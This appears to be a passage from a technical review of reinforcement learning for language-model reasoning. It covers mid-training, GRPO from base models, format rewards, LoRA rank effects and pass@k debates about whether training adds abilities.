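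Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions brought no further gain at first. When the mixture also included 1% instruction-following data, the short solutions began to help after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Long solutions, which included reflection and backtracking, helped much more but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy as answers became much longer. Wang and colleagues controlled this with a more detailed prompt and a length limit that rose in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

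OctoThinker trained its final models from Llama in two stages. The first stage used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. The second had three separate branches of 20 billion tokens each, with long solutions, short solutions or a mixture. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version of the long branch had the lowest average on four main tests, at 23.5, compared with 25.5 for the short branch, 27.3 for the mixture and 10.6 for the original Llama. After reinforcement learning, the long branch was the strongest and roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B.

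The result shows that Llama's poor response was not a fixed property of its architecture or size, though it doesn't show that Qwen's advantage came from the same kind of data. Some of the added solutions came from datasets built around GSM8K and MATH, two of the evaluation benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the tests affected the gains. Many of the long solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so the long branch had been trained to imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning began. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and ran reinforcement learning only on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

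### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

More mid-training leaves less of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied this trade-off with 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch. They used a program to generate all the training text as arithmetic word problems, so they could control the number of operations in each problem and the story around it. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

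The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations from 10 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and GRPO, mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. By their count, mid-training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10, with 2 to generate the token, 2 for the reference model and 6 for the update, so it uses 5/3 as much compute per token. With 1,024 problems per step, six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, 100 steps of reinforcement learning use as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

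On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models were most accurate on a single attempt when 80% of the budget went to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement learning. On harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split did best. The main experiment mistakenly pairs 100 steps of reinforcement learning with only 1 billion tokens of mid-training, about half of what the paper's compute-conversion formula gives. An appendix corrects this and finds the same pattern at several budgets. In the same appendix, with compute worth 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone was best at finding at least one correct answer to the hardest problems in 128 attempts.

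These ratios won't apply directly to large models. The formula counts generation as a fifth of the computing used for reinforcement learning, but in Olmo 3's run, generation took about five times as much computing as the updates. For a real reasoning model, the same amount of computing would allow much less reinforcement learning than the formula implies.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much earlier exposure reinforcement learning needs. They pre-trained models mainly on problems about animals in zoos, with a small, varying share of two-operation problems about schools. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models equally on both settings, with problems of up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, the models failed to learn the harder school problems. With 1%, they could solve school problems with up to 20 operations.

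The amount needed depends on what the examples contain, so the 1% figure (about 100 million tokens here) is not a general threshold. When the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for the model's skill to transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

### Mid-training for software agents

Mid-training now also prepares models to work as agents, which use tools over many steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA does this for its Nemotron 3.5 models. About 41% of the training mixture came from proposed code changes and the discussions around them, and 20% came from whole software repositories. Another 20% was ordinary pre-training data, included to preserve the model's earlier skills. Only 10% was agent traces, which are records of a model calling tools, reading the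 results and acting on them.

The team gave each model the same supervised fine-tuning with and without mid-training. For the smaller model, Lightning, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7 to 64.5, and the score on a version of the test covering more programming languages from 55.8 to 62.8. For the larger model, Super, 280 billion tokens raised the score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7. Two of Super's other programming scores fell by one or two points.

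Most of the benefit came from the agent traces. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, Lightning scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Verified without mid-training, 60.5 after mid-training without traces and 63.5 with them. The traces also made the model less sensitive to its harness, the software that passes it instructions and tool results. Without mid-training, the model's score ranged from 42.1 to 59.7 across six harnesses. With the full mixture, it ranged from 50.0 to 63.5 and was higher with every harness. A harness affects an agent's score much as a chat template affects a maths score, and mid-training on traces from more than ten harnesses may have reduced the mismatch between model and harness.

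Agent-focused training can weaken other abilities. After 100 billion tokens at the learning rate the team chose for Lightning, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 79.7 to 61.7. At a fifth of that rate, the score fell only to 78.8, but the gains for agent work were also smaller. A researcher who picked the agent-focused checkpoint to study mathematical reasoning would start from a weaker model and might not know why.

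The study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues ran only 20 GRPO steps, with one random seed, on two supervised fine-tuned versions of Lightning. On SWE-bench Verified, the version with mid-training went from 63.2 to 63.0, and the version without it went from 61.2 to 60.4. The mid-trained version kept its lead, but neither model improved, so the experiment can't show whether mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning. The supervised comparisons were also single runs, and the team did not test whether the same tokens would have helped as much in longer pre-training or fine-tuning.

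### What counts as a base model

Many released base models no longer fit the conventional definition. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines a base model as one that treats instructions as text to complete. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers increasingly put instruction data into earlier training, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. NVIDIA goes further in its mid-training. It puts agent traces, which make up a tenth of the data, in a chat template and computes the loss only on the assistant's turns, as it does in supervised fine-tuning, so the two stages are nearly the same for that data.

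One option is to reserve "base" for models trained only on raw text. Many published examples of zero RL on Qwen2.5 would then count as reinforcement learning after an undeclared form of supervised training. Liu and colleagues lean toward this view, warning that these models already behave as if they had been through SFT and so may be unsuitable for reproducing R1-Zero. But it is hard to say what counts as raw text. The web contains many textbooks with worked answers and forums where people correct their own mistakes, and even the nearly pure DeepSeek-V3-Base showed self-reflection. The instruction-free TrueBase was also trained partly on synthetic text.

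The other, more practical option is to call a model "base" if it is released before dedicated post-training. Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 then both qualify, but the label doesn't show whether a model has already been trained to imitate worked solutions or assistant replies. Researchers who use the word this way have to describe the model's training history separately, as far as the developer has disclosed it.

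Claims about the cost of reinforcement learning can leave out the earlier training it depends on. Liu and colleagues trained their best model in 27 hours on eight A100 processors, but the run could be that short only because Alibaba had already trained the base model on mathematics. Wang and colleagues needed 220 billion tokens of mid-training to bring Llama to a similar starting point.

Earlier training matters most for claims that reinforcement learning created a new ability. If researchers sample answers from the checkpoint in several prompt formats before reinforcement learning, they can show that it made a habit more common. But they would need the earlier training data to tell whether the model had already been trained to imitate examples of that habit.

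## Reinforcement learning directly from a base model

Because zero RL skips supervised fine-tuning, its success depends heavily on how often the base model already answers correctly.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is the earlier question about a train that covers 60 km in 45 minutes. The model samples eight answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A program extracts the final answer from each one, compares it with the reference answer of 80 km/h, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then converts each reward into a weight, called the advantage:

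Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

For every token in an answer, the training program divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, then multiplies this ratio by the answer's advantage. The optimiser adjusts the weights to increase the total, so the tokens in the two correct answers become more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely. GRPO clips the ratio to limit each update, and many versions add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the reference model. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage,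 so training also reinforces a mistaken line in a correct answer.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty, if there is one, then changes the weights, and that these updates can make the model worse on hard prompts.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in a group of eight with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The model learns nothing from the other 92% of groups, which take just as much compute to generate. With 32 answers per group, the probability rises to about 28%, but generation takes four times the compute. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that the success rate must be between about 18% and 82% for at least 80% of groups of eight to contain both right and wrong answers.

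Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. A single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves the division out because this weight grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero. Dr. GRPO, the modified algorithm from Liu and colleagues, also omits the division.

### Ten base models

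In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models from four developers to see whether zero RL works beyond the Qwen2.5 family. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each step used 1,024 prompts with eight answers each, so one pass through the problems took about eight steps.

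The team sorted the problems into three overlapping sets. The easy set contained GSM8K and level 1 of MATH, the medium set levels 1 to 4 of MATH, and the hard set levels 3 to 5. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 |
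| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 | 61.9 |

All ten improved, which is good evidence that zero RL does not depend on Qwen. The table doesn't show which models benefit most, though, because the problem sets differed, four of the weaker models had a simpler prompt, and the two largest had a KL penalty ten times as strong.

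Gains also varied widely between tests. Llama rose from 39.7 to 79.2 on GSM8K, which accounts for more than half of its average gain, but it had trained on GSM8K's training problems. It solved no AIME 2024 problems in a single run before or after training. The team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, for the starting models but sampled from the trained ones. In a separate AIME comparison with 32 samples and the same settings for both, Mistral-Small-24B rose from 0.5 to 13.1 and Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.3 to 15.6, while Llama stayed at 0.2.

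Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer a question at all. After training only on mathematics, Mistral-Small-24B went from 31.7 to 78.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 8,000 maths problems can't have taught the model that much law and history, so it more likely learned to finish with an answer that the scoring program could read, which may also have raised its maths scores. Zeng and colleagues instead present the MMLU gain as generalisation. The model's pass@k also rose, but researchers dispute what such a rise shows.

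### Longer answers

Answers grew longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers went from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. The exception was Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, whose limit of about 4,000 tokens at once left little room for longer answers.

Growing answer length can be a sign that training is failing, although many researchers treat it as a sign that a model is learning to reason. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the share of answers that hit the length limit, and measured the average length of the others separately. For most models, fewer than 5% of answers hit the limit. Mistral-7B's answers hit it much more often, and the team found incoherent text in a mixture of languages among them. Its average score had still more than tripled, so neither accuracy nor length alone would have revealed the problem. Checking and backtracking became more common in several models,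 but changed little in the larger Qwen models, which already did both.

How the loss is added up can also lengthen answers. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters from Ant's Ling-2.5 family. They began with a loss that sums over all tokens, so a long correct answer has more influence than a short one. This encouraged the models to write out their reasoning, but the answers eventually filled with redundant steps. The team then switched to averaging the loss over each answer's length.

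### Format rewards

Developers often reward a model for putting its final answer in a box or between tags, so that the checker can find it. Base models may not follow this format at first. Zeng and colleagues compared their plain reward with a stricter one that gave −1 to any answer in the wrong format. Under the stricter rule, Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but it lost accuracy later in training, and its answers became much shorter.

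Under the advantage formula, such a penalty can do harm. Suppose two of eight answers are correct but lack the box, while the six wrong ones have it. The correct answers get a reward of −1 and the wrong ones get 0. After normalisation, the correct answers have an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58, so the update makes the correct answers less likely.

Milder format rewards can work. Tang and colleagues added together two rewards, each worth up to one point, for using the required tags and for answering correctly. Their trillion-parameter model reached 84.2% on AIME 2026 after its first stage of reinforcement learning. In a test on the smaller model, however, one format rule made answers grow uncontrollably without raising the reward, while another taught the model to stop properly. A group starting from a weak base model would do better to write a more forgiving checker than to penalise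 answers the checker can't read.

### Matching the problems to the model

Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on all three problem sets. Mistral did worse as the problems became harder. On the hard set it rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without improving. Qwen showed the opposite pattern and gained least from the easy set, where its answers became shorter. The advantage formula predicts this, since most of Mistral's groups of answers to hard problems would be entirely wrong and most of Qwen's to easy problems entirely right.

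Sampling more answers per prompt makes more problems useful for training. After 100 steps, Mistral-Small-24B's average score was about 6 points higher with 32 answers per prompt than with 8. Training became unstable with 4.

Some problems go unsolved even after many attempts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 2,000 competition problems and found that the model answered 147 of them incorrectly every time. Most of these 147 problems contributed nothing throughout training. However, 64 failures don't prove that the success rate is zero, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

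*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of problems the model answered only incorrectly and its relative performance. This correlation doesn't show how much harm such problems do, because a better model will fail fewer problems anyway.

### Supervised fine-tuning first

A short round of SFT may help a base model that follows instructions badly, but it can also limit the score the model reaches through later reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions. The fine-tuned versions began reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but levelled off at a lower score. That score was lower after 500 steps of SFT than after 100.

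General instruction data had a similar effect. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 49.6 without SFT, 48.2 with 10 steps of SFT, 44.6 with 20, 38.9 with 200 and 34.0 with 4,000. Most of the loss was on harder tests. With 4,000 steps, the MATH-500 score was 52.0 instead of 70.6, while GSM8K fell only from 92.0 to 87.7. These are the best results within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so longer runs might have recovered some of the loss. The team also tested only one model, and neither dataset contained the long reasoning traces that developers now commonly use for SFT.

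SFT can be necessary for a model that almost never succeeds. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) started separate reinforcement-learning runs from checkpoints saved during SFT. From the checkpoint 21% of the way through, the reward stayed at zero with all three of the paper's task representations. From the 43% checkpoint, it rose with two of the three. To train a model to write database queries, *ReToolSQL* (2026) finds the training questions that the model fails in all 16 attempts and adds worked reasoning for them to the SFT data, so that reinforcement learning has some correct answers to these questions from its first step.

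Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning helps less as the starting model improves. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found this with models that take both images and text. SFT helped the weaker models but added less than one point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The choice of SFT examples also matters. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) ran 300 steps of GRPO from three versions of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The version that had first imitated a stronger model's solutions earned more reward in training than the version with no SFT, but did no better on held-out tasks. The third version, trained on written critiques, scored about 5% higher than both. The paper suggests that imitation had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified.

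Tang and colleagues used no outside solutions. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, they took the model's shortest correct answer to each question, removed redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. The score on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and a second stage of reinforcement learning raised it further, to 92.5%.

### When no answer is correct

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, October 2025) tests methods that might help when a model never succeeds at a task. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed this with ten branches of ten nodes each. It is an instruct model, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages are zero for any starting model.

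All four methods they tried left the success rate at zero:

- **Dr. GRPO** uses only the reward for the final answer, so every advantage was zero.
- **VinePPO** scores each step by sampling continuations from just before and just after it and comparing how often they succeed. None succeeded, so every step scored zero.
- **Progress rewards** make a similar comparison with continuations from a different model, called a prover. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried stronger provers that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. At least half the steps then received a non-zero score, but the model's answers often degenerated into repetition, perhaps because the provers were too unlike it.
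- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewards a model for getting at least one of several answers right, to encourage variety. When nearly every answer fails, it pushes very strongly against the wrong ones, and the model began repeating the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this, but the model still didn't learn.

The methods did work on an easier version with three branches of three nodes, where the model's initial success rate was about 20%.

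Ordinary Dr. GRPO did learn to solve the large graphs too when half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes. Much easier graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so a researcher doesn't need to know in advance which size will be useful.

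Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, got the opposite result with mathematics problems. They compared training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it almost never solved with training it on those plus 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The mixture brought faster progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems that already produce rewards, at the expense of progress on the others.

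The difference may come from how much the easy and hard problems have in common. A model can solve small and large graphs by following a branch, backing up and trying the next, but two competition problems may share very little. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem slowed learning less than an unrelated one, but the model still learned fastest from the hard problem alone.

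They had more success with hints. They put the opening of a known solution into the prompt and told the model to build on it. They also trained the model on the same problem without the hint. The model solved about 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts, with no hint at test time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* also uses partial solutions, but varies how much it reveals, aiming for half the answers in a group to be correct. That rate gives the greatest total positive advantage when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Both approaches need someone to supply solutions, but the model trains only on text it wrote itself.

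### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model.

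LoRA mainly saves memory, because the optimiser stores gradients and running averages only for A and B. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that a training pass with LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the usual computation. Generation takes about as much computation with LoRA as without it, so in a run like Olmo 3's, which used most of its computation for generation, LoRA would save only about 6% of the total.

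Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen3-8B-Base on the larger DeepMath dataset, choosing the best learning rate for each condition. LoRA generally needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. LoRA also worked best when applied to all layers, whereas many earlier projects had adapted only the attention layers.

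The company's explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries very little information. Its MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, that comes to 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. This argument is about capacity, so training could still be unstable at any particular rank.

In November 2026 Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, reported a sudden failure at higher ranks. They trained the Qwen3 8B base model on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems:

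| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Both studies used α = 32, the same scaling rule and, for their DeepMath runs, the same base model. But Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each rank and kept it constant. Kazakov and Javat used a single rate of 10⁻⁵ with a warm-up and gradual decay, because constant rates made their runs collapse. They went through the problems once, with eight answers per problem. The run's 674 updates imply that their batch size of 64 refers to answers, so each update used only eight problems.

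Using a single learning rate for all ranks may explain the collapse, but this explanation is not fully convincing. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Small batches don't explain the collapse on their own either. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size, rank 64 fell to 8.7%, although this also halved the number of updates. They accept that tuning each rank separately could change where training fails. Trying several learning rates at rank 128 would test this directly.

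Rank 128 can work with other training methods. *SRPO* (2026) reports that rank 128 reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, using a method that gives feedback on every token.

Kazakov and Javat repeated only ranks 8, 64 and 256 with a second random seed. Rank 64 worked again, scoring 73.8%, and rank 256 failed again, so the collapse is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the 4.7% at rank 128 comes from a single seed. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% across three seeds.

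The study also tested LoRA and QuanTA, an adapter built from several small tensors, on three base models. Qwen3 8B reached 79.3% with its best LoRA setting and 84.0% with QuanTA. Llama 3.1 8B reached 2.7% and 3.9% respectively, and Apertus 8B reached 2.3% and 3.5%. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the best kind of adapter may depend on how long a model was pre-trained, since Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the other two on about 15 trillion each.

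This comparison used one seed per result, and even for Qwen, QuanTA's advantage is smaller than the variation between seeds. Llama and Apertus solved so few problems that their scores are almost no evidence of which adapter suits them. On the easier MATH dataset, Llama averaged 30.2% over three seeds with LoRA and 16.4% with QuanTA, but one QuanTA run collapsed to 0.8%. A fair test would give each model problems it can sometimes solve and use enough seeds to distinguish a poor adapter from an unlucky run.

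## Predicting what further training can achieve

Researchers can often judge whether reinforcement learning will help before running it. They sample many answers to each problem from the starting model and measure how often at least one is correct.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate. Evaluators therefore sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

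pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen answers are all wrong. Evaluators average the result over all the problems in a test.

Suppose 1 of 16 sampled answers is correct and an evaluator wants to estimate pass@8. Of the 12,870 ways to choose 8 answers from the 16, 6,435 leave out the correct one, so the estimate is 0.5. Using the observed success rate of 1/16 to calculate 1 − (15/16)⁸ gives about 0.40, but this method underestimates pass@k on average.

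Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Code that passes a good set of tests is much less likely to be a lucky guess. In mathematics, researchers have to read some of the reasoning to find out whether the model solved the problem.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

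A rise in pass@1 can mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably gives correct answers it used to give rarely, which researchers call amplification. If the starting model solves the same problems given enough attempts, amplification is the more likely explanation.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Their mathematics tests included several of the zero-RL models from Zeng and colleagues. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without solved examples, and produced up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30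 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

The team also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures as training went on:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
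| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. The trained model still scored below the starting model at large k when its sampling temperature was raised to make its answers equally varied, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

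Guessing does not seem to explain the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

However, such checks can miss mistakes. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution still reaches the right answer, 73.

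Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR keeps a model within the limits of its base model. They contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

These tests provide strong evidence for amplification, but pass@k can't establish a model's limits, because even 1,024 failed attempts don't prove that the model can never solve a problem. Amplification is also useful, because few users want to search through 256 answers for the right one.

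Training length could matter too. *ProRL* (2025) takes the opposing view in its full title, which says that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model, although in their own 450-step run the trained model was falling further behind.

### Combining known skills

Comparing pass@k at large k works poorly when the starting model already solves nearly every problem. Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, so training could add almost no problems to those it could already solve. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built an artificial task in which they controlled what the model knew.

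The model had to predict what a function does to a string of characters. For example, one function might reverse a string, turning "abc" into "cba", and another might repeat the last letter, turning "cba" into "cbaa". The model first learned individual functions by next-token training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another.

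The trained model could solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, so the training problems had to require combination.

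*OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the individual skills but rarely solved problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks.

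Models may combine skills more easily in programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations of moving objects, with 1,000 problems for each of six skills. The model could then combine skills it had learned separately, perhaps because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without inventing a new method. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a new kind of motion.

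*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. Its models were given chains of small problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

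The length of the training problems might explain the difference. A model that completes each part correctly 30% of the time, and makes no other mistakes, would solve a two-part problem 9% of the time but a five-part problem only 0.24% of the time. GRPO would have plenty of correct answers to reinforce on the two-part problems but almost none on the five-part ones.

Pass@k also doesn't show which methods a model has learned. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the Countdown game by representing each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. In another controlled setting, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pre-trained a model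 on simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more samples.

These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only ever amplifies complete solutions. However, they come mostly from small, artificial tasks, and combining known operations in a new way is a modest new ability.

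### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

The amplification dispute depends partly on what a model learned earlier, which outsiders can't inspect for Qwen or Llama. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical. They saved checkpoints along the way and trained each one further in several ways:

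- GRPO directly on the checkpoint, with 32 answers per problem
- SFT on one worked solution per problem
- SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem
- GRPO after either kind of SFT

Direct GRPO worked surprisingly early in pre-training, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onward, it beat SFT that used one worked solution per problem and matched SFT followed by GRPO, although the model saw no worked solutions during direct GRPO. SFT on all 23 solutions for each problem did better than direct GRPO at pass@8 and pass@32, so a model can still learn more from a large and varied set of solutions than from its own attempts.

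Results from the earliest checkpoints depended on the random seed. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the main results include only the successful runs. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@1 on GSM8K barely moved and pass@32 fell, but the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, so the reward alone would not have revealed the failure.

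Direct GRPO was less effective on the harder MATH problems, where it stayed behind SFT followed by GRPO. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they pre-trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the original 1-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, but GRPO didn't improve it any more. They then pre-trained another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning. This model gained much more from GRPO and matched SFT on one solution per problem.

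The extra data also required less compute, adding a fifth to the pre-training total, while the larger model roughly quadrupled it. But more than a billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the experiment shows the value of data that closely resembles the test. General mathematical text might help less.

Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with GRPO until accuracy stopped improving. Training with 5 answers per problem reached about the same final accuracy as training with 64, and usually needed less compute to get there. Zeng and colleagues had found a clear advantage for using more answers per problem, but they compared models after 100 steps.

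The most disputed finding concerns the range of problems a model can solve. When GRPO followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, whereas both rose when GRPO started from the pre-training checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT caused the narrowing of this range in earlier studies. They suggest that a model which has already seen solutions to the training problems mainly refines them, while one that hasn't seen them has to explore.

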